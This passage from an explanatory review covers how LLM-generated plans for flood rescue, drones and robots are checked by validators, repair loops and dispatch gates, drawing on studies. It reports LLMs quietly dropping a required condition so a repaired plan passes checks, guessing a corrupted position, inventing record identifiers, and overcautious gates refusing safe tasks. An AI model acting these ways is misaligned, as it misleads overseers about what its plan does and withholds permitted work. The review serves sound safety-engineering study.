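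The published results for the ambulances cover only their own delay, not the delay to everyone else. The simulation had only one junction, so it couldn't show whether clearing it would simply move the queue to the next one.

### Repairing a scheduler in a fraction of a second

In *MAFIG*, Zhao, Si and colleagues (2026) let a model change the scheduling software itself, but only the parts that an emergency affects. They divided the schedulers of a simulated port, a warehouse and an aircraft carrier's deck into 8, 15 and 25 small functions. When a report of an emergency arrives in words, one small model identifies the affected functions and another rewrites them. The system tests each new function and keeps it if it passes.

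Large models tend to write better repairs but take longer, and the aim is to avoid this trade-off between speed and quality. Both small models are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The one that writes the repairs was trained on a large model's examples, with extra weight on the lines the large model had changed. The table gives the success rate and average time per fault.

| Scenario (number of faults) | Small model alone | Limited to affected functions | Limited and trained | GLM-4.7, a large model |
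|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port (199) | 25.62%, 0.35 s | 62.81%, 0.32 s | 98.49%, 0.33 s | 89.95%, 27.44 s |
| Warehouse (398) | 25.87%, 0.38 s | 55.53%, 0.22 s | 94.97%, 0.23 s | 86.18%, 40.75 s |
| Deck (642) | 17.45%, 0.39 s | 48.91%, 0.16 s | 97.50%, 0.19 s | 83.49%, 32.06 s |

The small model was fast from the start. Limiting its task raised its success rate by 30 to 37 points, and training added another 36 to 49. The comparison with GLM-4.7 is less even because the large model had neither the narrower task nor training on these schedulers. It might have done better than 90% if it had also received only the affected functions, but it would probably still have been slower.

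Zhao and colleagues also don't define the "task success rate" they report. The only check they describe is a trial run of each new function, and they don't state what a function must do to pass. In one of their deck examples, a report moves one vehicle, puts two others out of service and describes an explosion in part of the deck. A repair that removed the two vehicles but left the explosion area open to traffic would make the same mistake as leaving out Mill Bridge, yet it would probably run without an error. If success only means that the code runs, the 97.50% could include such repairs.

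The simulated faults also came from 5, 8 and 15 known categories, and the system had the scheduler's current state along with each report. In a flood rescue, by contrast, the first caller may name the wrong bridge, and nobody may know where half the vehicles are.

The value of speed depends on the task. If missing a road closure delays an ambulance by 10 minutes, a planner that takes 30 seconds longer saves time on average when it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 30/600, or 5 percentage points. For a traffic signal that can change after 15 seconds, even a good answer may be useless if it takes 30 seconds.

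### Drones

A drone has even less time to wait for an answer. Two drones flying towards each other at 15 metres per second close a gap of 60 metres in two seconds, which a large model could easily spend on a single reply. Han, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey from October 2026, describe four ways to organise a fleet. Here is how each might work if six drones had to search the flooded town:

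- In pipeline dispatch, software divides the mission into stages. An LLM turns the request into a list of streets to search, and other programs assign the drones, plan their paths, set the schedule and monitor the flights.
- In global assignment, a central dispatcher decides on drones, routes and timing together, using information about the whole fleet. An LLM can translate the request into constraints and explain the result.
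- In decentralised dispatch, each drone picks its tasks from what it observes and from short messages to its neighbours. An LLM on board might report that smoke hides a street, but an auction or voting procedure settles which drone goes there.
- In divide-and-conquer dispatch, the system splits the mission, for example into districts, solves each part separately and then joins the results.

Each arrangement has a weak point. A pipeline allows a check after every stage, but a street missing from the first list will be missing from all the later ones. A central dispatcher needs a connection to the fleet, which a flood may cut. Drones that decide for themselves can keep working without that connection, but two of them may search the same house. Dividing the town into districts can leave a house on the boundary unsearched.

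Han and colleagues argue against giving the LLM direct flight control in any of the four. It can interpret the mission, divide it into tasks, select other programs and explain decisions to the operator. But LLMs do not model wind, battery use or collision avoidance precisely enough to fly a drone, so their output should be a proposal for other software to test. That software must enforce limits such as ‖qᵢ − qₖ‖ ≥ d_min, which keeps the positions qᵢ and qₖ of any two drones at least d_min apart. Reachability analysis, which computes where a vehicle could end up, can provide a similar check for road vehicles.

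The argument fits the results for routes and signals, but the survey doesn't test it. Many of the systems in its four arrangements use no language model, and the tasks it describes for LLMs in those arrangements are only suggestions. Preventing the model from controlling the motors also doesn't prevent errors in the mission itself. Han and colleagues warn that an LLM may invent a constraint, misread a map or ignore a battery limit before any path exists. If it leaves the school out of the search area, all six drones can follow their paths perfectly and still miss the people waiting there.

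## Checking and repairing a plan before it runs

When a plan fails a check, a system can send the error back to the language model and request a better plan while the boats are still at the dock. This repair loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. A validator tests the plan against its formal rules and reports the first one that the plan breaks.
3. The model receives the report and writes a new plan.
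4. The loop goes back to step 2. It stops when a plan passes or when the system reaches a fixed number of attempts.

Suppose the planner in the flood example is allowed three attempts, and its first plan puts all nine people from the school into boat 2, which has six seats. The table shows only boat 2 because boat 1's four steps are correct from the start.

| Attempt | Steps for boat 2 | Validator's report |
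|---|---|---|
| 1 | go(boat 2, school), load(boat 2, 9), go(boat 2, Hill Street), unload(boat 2) | load(boat 2, 9) needs nine free seats, but boat 2 has six |
| 2 | The same steps with load(boat 2, 6) | Every step can run, but three people are still at the school |
| 3 | The steps of attempt 2, then go(boat 2, school), load(boat 2, 3), go(boat 2, Hill Street), unload(boat 2) | The plan is valid |

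The second attempt corrects the reported error but leaves three people behind. The validator detects this only because the formal goal requires all thirteen people to be at the shelter.

If the validator reports only one error at a time, the planner can run out of attempts. Here the validator could not report that people were left at the school until the planner had corrected the number of seats. A plan with three such errors would need a fourth attempt, which this system doesn't allow. The validator could list every broken rule at once, but many later errors are only consequences of the first. In attempt 1, for example, unload(boat 2) also fails, because nobody got into the boat.

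### What each kind of check can guarantee

| Check | What it tests | Example of an error it finds | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL validation | Whether each step's preconditions hold and the last state meets the goal | Nine people in a boat for six | The recorded state, the descriptions of the actions and the formal goal |
| Model checking | Whether the plan keeps rules about order and time in every state it can reach | Boat 2 starts its second trip too early | The rules and a formal model of the plan |
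| Reachability analysis | Whether a vehicle can physically comply | A boat can't stop before it hits a wall | A model of the vehicle and predictions about everything near it |

PDDL validation, the check used in the flood example above, guarantees that the plan will run and reach the formal goal if the recorded state is correct and every action has exactly the effects in its description.

A simple validator follows one order of events, but two boats working in parallel can produce many. Boat 1's four steps and boat 2's eight can interleave in 495 ways. Suppose the dispatcher adds that Mill Lane must be empty before boat 2 returns to the school. If the validator runs all of boat 1's steps first, it finds no problem. A model checker covers all 495 orders, including those that break the rule because boat 2 sets off again while boat 1 is still on its way to Mill Lane.

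*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) adds model checking to a planning assistant for everyday tasks. GPT-4, a model long since superseded, writes a plan from the user's request, extracts the rules from that request and translates them into temporal logic. The user sees each rule in English and either confirms it or requests a new translation. PRISM, an existing model checker, then tests the plan against the confirmed rules, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts to satisfy them.

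Twelve people each tried the full system, two reduced versions and a plain LLM on two tasks, such as planning a week or escorting members of a quarrelling family through a hospital. They rated the full system significantly higher than the plain LLM for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. These ratings are opinions from a small group, and the study didn't measure how many plans were correct.

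One of the reduced versions kept the model checker but removed the step in which users confirm and correct the rules. Five of the twelve participants gave up on it after at most two attempts, because the system had mistranslated their rules and they couldn't correct the errors. One participant said they would have to double-check every solution anyway.

*VeriPlan* also has sliders that set how strictly each rule applies. The system is less likely to check a soft rule, and a plan that breaks one still counts as valid, with a warning. This suits preferences such as morning meetings, but one participant chose 70% for a rule against walking through the hospital without an escort, even though the task described the rule as a safety protocol. A dispatch system probably shouldn't let users soften safety rules such as "keep off River Road".

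### Can the vehicle physically comply?

PDDL validation treats go(boat 2, school) as a single event, so it can't check whether the boat will be able to stop or turn in time. Reachability analysis checks this by starting from the vehicle's current position and speed and calculating every position and speed the vehicle could have a fraction of a second later. It removes those that would cause a collision or break a rule, then repeats the calculation from the rest. If none remain at some step, the vehicle can't avoid colliding or breaking a rule.

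*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses this method to check an LLM's decisions for self-driving cars. The LLM ranks three combinations of a speed action and a lane action, such as "accelerate" and "move to the right lane". The software checks them in order and accepts the first that passes. If none passes, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill.

In one case, a car was approaching a German junction at 7.7 metres per second, and the user told it to "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, but after 2.4 seconds the car could no longer avoid the vehicle ahead. Its second choice, changing lane at the same speed, also led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the same lane, avoided a collision but failed once the researchers added traffic rules, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without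 braking abruptly. The car therefore had to make a fail-safe stop.

The researchers compared several versions of the system with DiLu, an earlier LLM driver that leaves the safety check to another LLM. They ran each version 30 times in each of three simulated motorway settings. The ranges in the table cover the three settings.

| System | Runs without a collision | Distance in completed runs | Time spent in fail-safe actions |
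|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 95–117 m | Not applicable |
| Reachability, most likely movements of other cars | 73–83% | 94–114 m | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 97–100% | 68–84 m | 25–26% |
| Reachability, all movements the model allows | 100% | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

Reachability analysis prevented every collision only when it considered every movement other cars could make under the model's assumptions. When it considered only the most likely movements and no traffic rules, it did worse than DiLu in the lightest traffic (83% against 93%). Adding traffic rules made the cars brake much more and cover less distance, partly because the simulation often started them too close together.

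The assumptions would be harder to get right for a rescue boat. The model of other traffic assumes that drivers have limited acceleration and follow certain rules, but a drifting tree doesn't follow traffic rules. The calculated set of positions also contains every position the vehicle can reach, and possibly a few that it can't. An empty set therefore proves that the vehicle can't comply, but if the set isn't empty, a compliant path may still not exist. Other software has to look for one, and the fail-safe manoeuvre has to be ready in case it doesn't find one.

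The check took an average of 0.033 seconds, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. A car moving at 7.7 metres per second travels about 43 metres while GPT-4o answers. There were only twelve combinations of actions, and the software could check all of them faster than either LLM in the timing test could suggest three. So the LLM wasn't needed to find a safe action, though it could help choose the one that best fitted the user's wishes. An LLM's suggestions are more valuable for a rescue with many vehicles and stops, where software can't try every combination.

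### Feedback for several machines

In the October 2026 study by Dai and colleagues, the system checks the order of tasks and the motion of several machines, and sends each type of error back to the part that can fix it.

The first stage, described earlier, compares the LLM's plan with the LLM's own rules about the order of tasks. In the second stage, the LLM gives each task a machine, an action and target values, and adds rules about positions and distances. A motion tool then searches for movements that carry out the plan and satisfy all the rules.

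If the LLM makes a formatting error in the second stage, it corrects only that stage. If the motion tool finds no feasible movement, the LLM goes back to the first stage, because it may have to divide the work differently. The tool's report identifies the tasks involved and one of four problems:

- The movement broke a rule, such as the minimum distance between trucks.
- Two parallel tasks needed the same machine, as when boat 2 has two trips at 14:00.
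- A machine could not stay in its current mode, for example because it had reached a limit of that mode.
- A machine could not start or finish an action because a required condition did not hold.

The system allows three rounds, each with up to three drafts of the first stage and four of the second, so it can produce up to 21 drafts before it stops.

Each of the study's seven scenes has four missions. The researchers ran every mission five times for each combination of three LLMs and four versions of the system (the full one and three reduced ones), for a total of 1,680 runs. A run counted as a success only if the movements also satisfied the original request.

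| Version (success rate, %) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.4 | 87.9 | 81.4 |
| No check of the tasks against the order rules | 73.6 | 73.6 | 78.6 |
| Reports state only that an error occurred | 65.0 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| No replanning after the motion tool fails | 42.1 | 54.3 | 50.0 |

Replanning helped most, raising success by 31 to 34 points. When the LLM learned from the reports only that something had gone wrong, success fell by 11 points for DeepSeek and by 23 to 24 for the other two models. The check on task order clearly helped GPT-5, but for the other models the difference was only four runs out of 140, which could easily be chance.

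The results for the earthquake scene are less consistent, and each model was run only 20 times per version. GPT-5 succeeded in 90% of runs with the full system and 50% without replanning. DeepSeek succeeded in 75% with the full system but 85% with the uninformative reports, a difference of two runs. Successful runs with the full system took three to six and a half minutes on average, depending on the model. That delay may be acceptable before a rescue team leaves, but not when a boat has already reached a blocked street.

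A simpler method can also do well with a strong model. In two household scenes, GPT-5 succeeded in 80% of runs with SMART-LLM, an earlier method without a repair loop, and in 90% and 100% with the full system. SMART-LLM took less than half as long as the full system.

### A safe plan that was no longer what was asked

The study's most revealing failure involved two trucks that had to drive in parallel on routes that crossed. In the successful repair described earlier, the LLM gave them new routes and kept them moving in parallel. But the researchers also saw LLMs respond to collision reports by having the trucks drive one after the other, which broke the requirement to drive in parallel.

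This removed the danger of a collision. The motion tool found a feasible movement and reported no error, because the trucks could carry out the plan safely. But the request was for the trucks to move in parallel, and the LLM had dropped that condition without flagging the change. Dai and colleagues count such cases as failures and describe the loss of the condition as unintentional. They don't report how many there were. In GPT-5's main results, every feasible plan for the truck scene also matched the request, so these cases probably came from other models or other versions of the system.

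The collision report identified the broken distance rule and the two driving tasks, but not the conditions the repair had to preserve. None of the rules printed in the paper requires the trucks to move at the same time. Only the plan's structure expressed that condition, so once the LLM changed the structure, there was no way to check whether the new plan still met it.

The deadline in the original example should have caught the error. Each straight route is about 14 metres long and the trucks cover one metre per second, so two trips in a row take about 28 seconds, longer than the 20-second deadline. The paper doesn't explain why the plan passed. The mission in those runs may have had no deadline, or the LLM may have changed it, since it can revise its rules along with its plan.

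The missing condition could be written as a rule:

F(begun₁ ∧ begun₂ ∧ ¬finished₁ ∧ ¬finished₂).

F means "at some point", so the rule requires at least one moment when both trucks have started and neither has finished. If truck 2 starts only when truck 1 arrives, there is no such moment. The study's program for checking task order could detect this before the motion tool ran. The rule would still accept trips that overlap by one second, and it would help only if the LLM couldn't delete it in the next round. A safer system would lock the rules once the dispatcher has confirmed them, and ask the dispatcher before relaxing any of them.

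Repair loops are especially prone to this error when an order is hard to satisfy, because they keep trying until something passes. Suppose that for an ordinary order, 60% of attempts are right and 3% are wrong but pass the checks. One in 21 accepted plans is then wrong. If only 3% of attempts are right for a harder order, and another 3% are wrong but pass, half of the accepted plans are wrong. Allowing more attempts makes the loop more likely to accept a plan, but doesn't make an accepted plan more likely to be right. In the study's main tests with GPT-5, about one accepted plan in 26 was wrong.

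If an order is impossible, any plan that passes the check is wrong, and the planner should refuse. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse in *Agent Planning Benchmark* by making solvable tasks unsolvable. When they removed a necessary tool, GPT-5 refused 75% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. With contradictory conditions, the rates were 80% and 72%. These models are from 2025, but the result is a good reason to let the check-and-repair loop end with "no valid plan" and a question for the dispatcher.

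### Critics that spoil a valid plan

Some systems use an LLM as a critic instead of a formal validator, or in addition to one. A critic can flag problems that no written rule covers, but it can also reject parts of a plan that are correct. In the flood, a critic might wrongly flag boat 2's second trip to the school as a duplicate and have the planner remove it, which would leave three people behind.

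Sun and colleagues warn of such over-correction. They tested 12 models on 4,209 planning cases and found that revision helped a lot with complete plans. It helped less when a model had to choose only the next one to three actions, where longer reflection could make a good answer worse. In a separate test on 400 tasks with simulated tools, revised plans led to better results for all three models.

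Part of the difference may come from how many answers were right before the critic revised them. For example, if a critic fixes 40% of the wrong plans but spoils 10% of the right ones, it raises the share of right plans from 50% to 65%, but lowers it from 90% to 85%. At these invented rates, the critic does harm whenever more than 80% of plans are already right. In the benchmark, GPT-4o got 57.6% of the short decisions right but only 19.5% of the complete plans, so there were more right answers to spoil among the short decisions.

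A dispatch system could keep the original plan and accept a revision only if it also passes the formal checks. In the flood case, the system would reject the revision that leaves out the second trip. If a critic raises an objection that the rules don't cover, the system could pass the objection to the dispatcher as a question.

### Letting a conventional planner finish the job

A system could give the LLM's faulty plan to a symbolic planner, a conventional program that searches through actions and states for a valid plan, instead of asking the LLM to try again. In the flood, the planner could keep go(boat 2, school), discard load(boat 2, 9) and work out the remaining trips. It might send boat 1 for the last three people, which would be faster.

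In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) used this kind of completion to measure how far faulty plans are from valid ones. Their software runs each plan until an action breaks a rule. It also compares the plan with a valid one to find the most useful parts, and a symbolic planner then completes the plan. The researchers present this as a measure of quality, not a repair method.

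The results suggest that invalid plans often contain little worth keeping. In 58.3% of them, the first action broke a rule. On average, only 3.55 actions per plan could run, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions. Even when all the actions in an invalid plan could run, they rarely brought the goal closer. A symbolic planner might do just as well starting from scratch as repairing such plans.

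Unlike an LLM, a symbolic planner also doesn't depend on familiar words. Debnath and colleagues showed the LLM's dependence by scrambling the names in block-stacking puzzles. The share of valid plans was 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with complete scrambling. Only the wording changed, so the logic of the puzzles can't explain the drop.

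In a repair loop, unfamiliar codes therefore make the LLM's proposals worse without weakening the validator. A service that labels its boats and landing places with codes would get more rejected plans and longer delays, but not necessarily more invalid plans that pass. The service could instead give the LLM descriptive names and have ordinary software convert them back to codes before the validator checks the plan.

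In another test by the same researchers, a symbolic planner solved all 300 sample problems, so passing any of them to the LLM could only lower the success rate. The comparison favours the symbolic planner, because the sample contained only problems that a simple search had already solved and the planner had no time limit. The problems also came in formal notation, whereas a person or program would have to translate a dispatcher's order before the planner could use it.

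### Who decides, and who writes the rules?

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that LLMs should propose plans and external checkers should decide whether to accept them. LLMs are good at producing ideas but unreliable at judging whether plans, including their own, are valid. If a sound checker makes the final decision, no plan that breaks its rules can be accepted, however poor the LLM's proposals are.

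Lee and colleagues cite an average success rate of 12% for GPT-4 on planning tasks. Models have improved since then, but the argument for checking plans doesn't depend on that figure. A better model needs fewer attempts to produce a plan that passes, and the checker gives the same guarantee whichever model wrote it.

The main objection is that the guarantee covers only the written rules. A sound checker with no rule about the canal gate will accept a plan that floods the shelter. A written rule can also be wrong. *VeriPlan* gives its LLM example translations of rules into formulas, including one for picking up children from school at 4 pm on weekdays. The formula requires only that a pickup happen some time after 4 pm, so a plan that leaves the children waiting until 9 pm would pass. A user who sees only an English version of the rule might well approve it.

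Even experts have to make choices that the original text leaves open. German traffic law requires a driver to keep far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. For *SANDRA*, this becomes a minimum distance of

v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vt,

where v is the car's speed, a its strongest braking and t its reaction time, while w and b are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. In the simulations, a was 6 metres per second squared and t was 0.4 seconds. At 20 metres per second behind a stationary vehicle, the minimum is about 41 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be about 53. The law specifies neither number.

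The argument for sound checkers is strongest for standing rules, such as those about the number of seats in a boat or the distance between two vehicles. Experts can write these rules in advance, test them on past incidents and use them for every plan. The argument is weaker for conditions that first appear in a dispatcher's order, such as "at the same time". An LLM has to turn these into rules within seconds, and nobody has tested the result.

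## Refusing invalid steps at the moment of dispatch

A validator can check a whole plan before anything moves, but some of the information it needs may not be available yet. In the search mission by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, the rover has no destination until the drone has found the victim. The planner therefore writes navigate_to(target="victim"), and software fills in the position when the rover is due to leave.

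Other facts, such as whether a boat is in service, exist at planning time but can change before the step runs. A dispatch gate handles both cases with a deterministic check that admits or refuses each step just before it runs. Sending the controller a step that is ungrounded or invalid in the current state is called a false dispatch.

### Five checks

Suppose the flood dispatcher types, "Find the man who phoned from a roof, send boat 1 to him and take him to Hill Street." In the plan, a drone searches the area, then boat 1 goes to the man, loads him, goes to Hill Street and unloads. The gate that Liu and colleagues built makes five checks, which would refuse errors like these:

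| Check | Step refused | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The skill exists on the chosen machine | load(drone 1, 1) | The drone can't carry people |
| The arguments are valid and match the request | go(boat 1, dock) | The dock is a real place, but the dispatcher named Hill Street |
| The step is next in the permitted order | go(boat 1, Hill Street), straight after the search | Boat 1 has not picked up the man |
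| The current state allows the step | go(boat 1, man) | Boat 1 has gone out of service |
| Values produced at run time are present | go(boat 1, man) | The drone has finished its search but sent no position |

The last error would pass the check on order, because the search is complete and the boat's trip is the next step.

The system checks the whole plan once before it starts and allows the model one rewrite. A gate then checks each step again at dispatch and marks each approved step as used, so no software can repeat it unnoticed. The model's prompt and the gate take their rules from the same file, so an update can't change one without the other.

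### A drone, a rover and eight faults

The researchers tested the gate in 20 simulated scenarios, all with OpenAI's small model gpt-5.4-mini. Twelve had no faults. In the other eight, a robot was unavailable (four), the user asked for a destination outside the permitted area (two), the victim's position arrived corrupted (one), or the drone failed to detect the victim (one).

The study compared the model's planning under four conditions: without a list of skills, with the list, with the list and the workflow rules, and with the list, the rules and the gate.

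| Measure | No list | List | List and rules | List, rules and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded steps | 51% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Plans that could run | 25% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Plans that broke a workflow rule | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False dispatch | 53% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| Injected faults stopped | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average planning time | 1.4 s | 1.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s |

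The list of skills largely solved the grounding problem, but false dispatch stayed at 23% (95% interval 14 to 37%). The gate reduced it to 0% (0 to 8%). With only eight faults, the interval for the share of faults that the gate stops is wide (68 to 100%). The gate refused nothing in the 12 fault-free scenarios, but this is weak evidence that it rarely refuses good steps, because a gate that wrongly stopped one good mission in five would still have about a 7% chance of stopping none of the 12.

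When the model had the rules but no gate enforced them, the system sent all eight faulty steps, and six of them moved a robot. Robots marked as unavailable received commands. A rover kept driving towards a destination outside the permitted area until the mission reached its 300-second limit. The other two moved nothing because the navigation software rejected their malformed destinations.

The system sent every faulty step, so the 23% must be a share of all steps, not just the faulty ones. The figure therefore depends on how many faults the researchers injected, and a rescue service couldn't use it to predict its own error rate.

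Six of the eight faults appeared only at dispatch, after the model had written its plan. In the other two, the user asked for an invalid destination and the model copied it correctly. The result therefore also doesn't show that the model disregarded the rules. All the other plans by the model with the list could run as written. The test shows that a good plan still needs a check at the moment of dispatch, and that a better prompt can't replace that check.

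### The same plans with and without the gate

In a second testbed, a humanoid robot loads objects onto a four-legged robot, which carries them to another room. The 20 scenarios again included eight faults. The tests ran the real checking code with stand-ins for the robots, so no robot moved. The false dispatch rate was 94% without the list of skills, 29% with it, 26% with the list and rules, and 0% with the gate (0 to 10%).

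Here the model made more mistakes of its own. Even with the rules in its prompt, 15% of its plans would have broken at least one. One rule is that the four-legged robot can't leave until the humanoid has loaded it.

Because the model wrote new plans for each condition, some of the difference could have come from chance variation between plans. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues had the model write one plan for each scenario, then ran the identical plans with and without the gate. False dispatches fell from 9 of 35 steps (25.7%) without the gate to none with it.

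The researchers also ran two trials on the real robots. In one, the humanoid handed a red cube to a person nearby. In the other, it loaded the cube onto the four-legged robot for a person across the room. Both trials succeeded, but two are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

### A guessed coordinate and a redirected delivery

In the scenario with the corrupted position, the drone had detected the victim, but the coordinates arrived as "not a number". Liu and colleagues report that without the gate, the model estimated a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. A format check would not catch this, because the estimate is a plausible pair of numbers. The gate instead ignores the model's numbers and reads the position from the system's record. If the record has no usable position, the gate refuses the step.

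This account is hard to reconcile with the other results. The two faulty steps that caused no movement were apparently the ones with the corrupted position and the missed victim, and the navigation software rejected both as malformed. If the model had guessed a plausible value, the software should have accepted it. Perhaps the model guessed in some runs and passed on the corrupted value in others.

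Models also invent inputs when they look up information. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, answered questions about a factory. With no restriction on its inputs, it made up 43% of the identifiers across 72 tool calls. In one case, the made-up identifier matched no records, and the agent reported that a machine had no defects. A flood planner could look up the school under the wrong code, find nobody listed as waiting there and send no boat. A gate that checks only movements would miss this error because there would be no step to refuse.

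The second testbed produced a different kind of wrong destination. The request was to carry a red cube to "the rooftop helipad", a place the system did not have. The model's response depended on what it knew:

- Without a list of skills, it invented a skill.
- With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the invalid destination.
- With the list and the workflow rules, it sent the robot to "dropoff", a real place that nobody had asked for.

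The researchers call this retrieval-induced substitution. More information helped the model write a step that could run, but made the error harder to find. A lookup would catch the first two errors but not "dropoff". The gate caught it with the request containment rule, which bans replacing a destination the user named. The published example is a single request, so it doesn't show how often models make this error.

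When requests are ambiguous, agents often seem to choose the right action but apply it to the wrong target. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested five models on 60 tasks designed to cause this error, for example by having the agent reschedule one of several similar events. Methods that focused on choosing the action never picked the wrong tool, but they acted on the wrong target in 24 to 26% of runs. Methods that also checked the target made no such errors in this test.

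Request containment works only if software can identify which words in the order name a place or a unit. "Take him to Hill Street" is easy to interpret, but "Take him to the shelter" is ambiguous if the town has opened three shelters. If an LLM decides which shelter the dispatcher meant, the gate may enforce the LLM's mistake.

### What the gate could not have caught

All eight injected faults were of kinds the gate had rules for, and the measure of false dispatch uses much the same conditions as the gate. A correctly programmed gate should therefore score 0%, so the result mostly confirms that the software works as designed.

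Real faults may not match any rule. The ambulance with a flat battery would pass, because the dispatch board listed it as free. If the drone mistook a floating coat for a person, it would send a usable position inside the permitted area, and the gate would let the boat go. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on other software to handle a failed grasp or a navigation error during an approved step.

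People also wrote all the rules by hand, which was manageable for a drone and a rover with six skills and four permitted workflows. A town's emergency service has many more skills and workflows, and some change during a disaster. The researchers leave open how far hand-written rules can scale.

### Evidence from other gates

Other teams have also found that gates reduce errors, though their gates work differently. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested current models that control a robot arm directly. Its gates are AI models that score how safe an action looks in the camera images. They are less predictable than fixed rules, but they can assess hazards that are hard to write down, such as carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. One gate reviews the task, another reviews each action, and a third pauses a long action just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something.

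Without the gates, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caused harm or a clear risk of it in 11.2% of simulated runs. With them, it caused neither in 276 runs, and the share of runs that ended in safe success rose slightly, from 79.0% to 80.8%. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the rate of harm or clear risk fell from 61.2% to 12.7%, so the gates did not make a weak planner safe. The planners with gates also received a written safety policy, which may account for some of the improvement.

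With the gates, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models each completed 11 of 13 tasks on a real robot and caused no harm in any of the 13. All four failed the same two tasks with or without the gates: moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures to excessive caution near people, which would be a serious handicap in a rescue.

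*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which mainly checks the user's command before any planning begins. An LLM lists the possible hazards, and software matches them to hand-written templates. Fixed rules then authorise the command, defer it to a person or reject it. With GPT-4o, now an old model, SafeGate authorised none of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones (92.8%).

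GPT-4o alone also authorised no unsafe commands, but it deferred 48.2% of the safe ones. SafeGate's fixed rules therefore reduced unnecessary questions in this test, but not unsafe decisions. They also reduced useful questions, since SafeGate deferred only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. SafeGate also authorises any command that no rule applies to, so it could authorise a dangerous one if the LLM overlooks the hazard.

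SafeGate held up 6 of 83 safe commands, which matters because most commands in ordinary use are safe. If 20 of 1,000 commands were unsafe, a gate with SafeGate's rates would stop all 20 but also hold up about 71 safe ones. Nearly four in five of its interventions would be mistakes.

Approval at dispatch also doesn't cover what happens during the step. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated robots whose situation changed after they had started an action, for example because a person came too close. Systems that checked only before each action detected none of these changes. Continuous monitoring detected 61.3% and cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. The researchers chose and injected the changes themselves, so the rates are weak evidence of how well monitoring would work in real use. Still, the result supports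 Lima and colleagues' suggestion to watch for events while an action runs.

### What should happen after a refusal

A refused step can leave someone waiting for help. The gate in Liu and colleagues' system refuses the step and reports the problem, but it doesn't look for another way to do the job. The researchers chose eight faults that no new plan could fix, so their experiments don't test recovery.

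Suppose the drone finds the man on the roof at 14:00, but his position arrives corrupted, so the gate blocks boat 1's dispatch. The water will reach him at 14:20 and the trip takes 12 minutes, so the boat has to leave by 14:08.

| Response to the refusal | Boat leaves | Boat arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Software asks the drone to send the position again | 14:01 | 14:13 |
| The drone repeats its search, which takes 6 minutes | 14:06 | 14:18 |
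| The dispatcher reads the report at 14:09 and asks for the position | 14:10 | 14:22, too late |

The refusal was right in all three cases, but the man is safe only in the first two. The system could try the quick remedies itself and alert the dispatcher at the same time. The alert should include the deadline of 14:08, because a dispatcher with twenty other messages can't tell how urgent the problem is from "no position available".

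Stopping isn't always safe. When SafeGate detects a violation during a task, it halts the robot and rejects all later actions. That makes sense for a robot arm in a kitchen, but a boat halted this way with four people aboard would drift in the current, and the software would block its return to the shelter.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) uses a better rule for drones. If the data on a drone's state are missing or out of date, the software refuses take-offs and new destinations but still allows the drone to land, return or hold its position. A similar rule for boats could always allow a return to the last safe landing place if the way back is still open.

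Ramos Silva and Burke's software checks every command from the LLM, and the checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds. A gate with fixed rules therefore adds negligible delay, and its real drawback comes from the commands it refuses. In 110 simulated trials in which the user ordered a flight far outside the permitted zone, no drone left the zone, though in some trials the model declined the order, so the software did not have to block it. The researchers wrote most of their safety tests themselves, and warn that the software "cannot guarantee the commander's intent".

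If boat 1 is out of service, boat 2 may be able to go instead. But the dispatcher named boat 1, so request containment forbids the swap. The dispatcher may have chosen boat 1 for a reason, such as a paramedic on board, or may just have typed the first number that came to mind. The software can't distinguish these cases, so it should prompt the dispatcher to approve or reject the swap.

Dispatchers could avoid some of these questions by stating in advance what may change. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's test missions, for example, the user tells the drone to fly to the nearest hospital and, if the software refuses that destination as out of range, to look for a closer one. Similarly, an order such as "send boat 1, or any boat with a paramedic" would let the planner substitute another boat, but only one with a paramedic.

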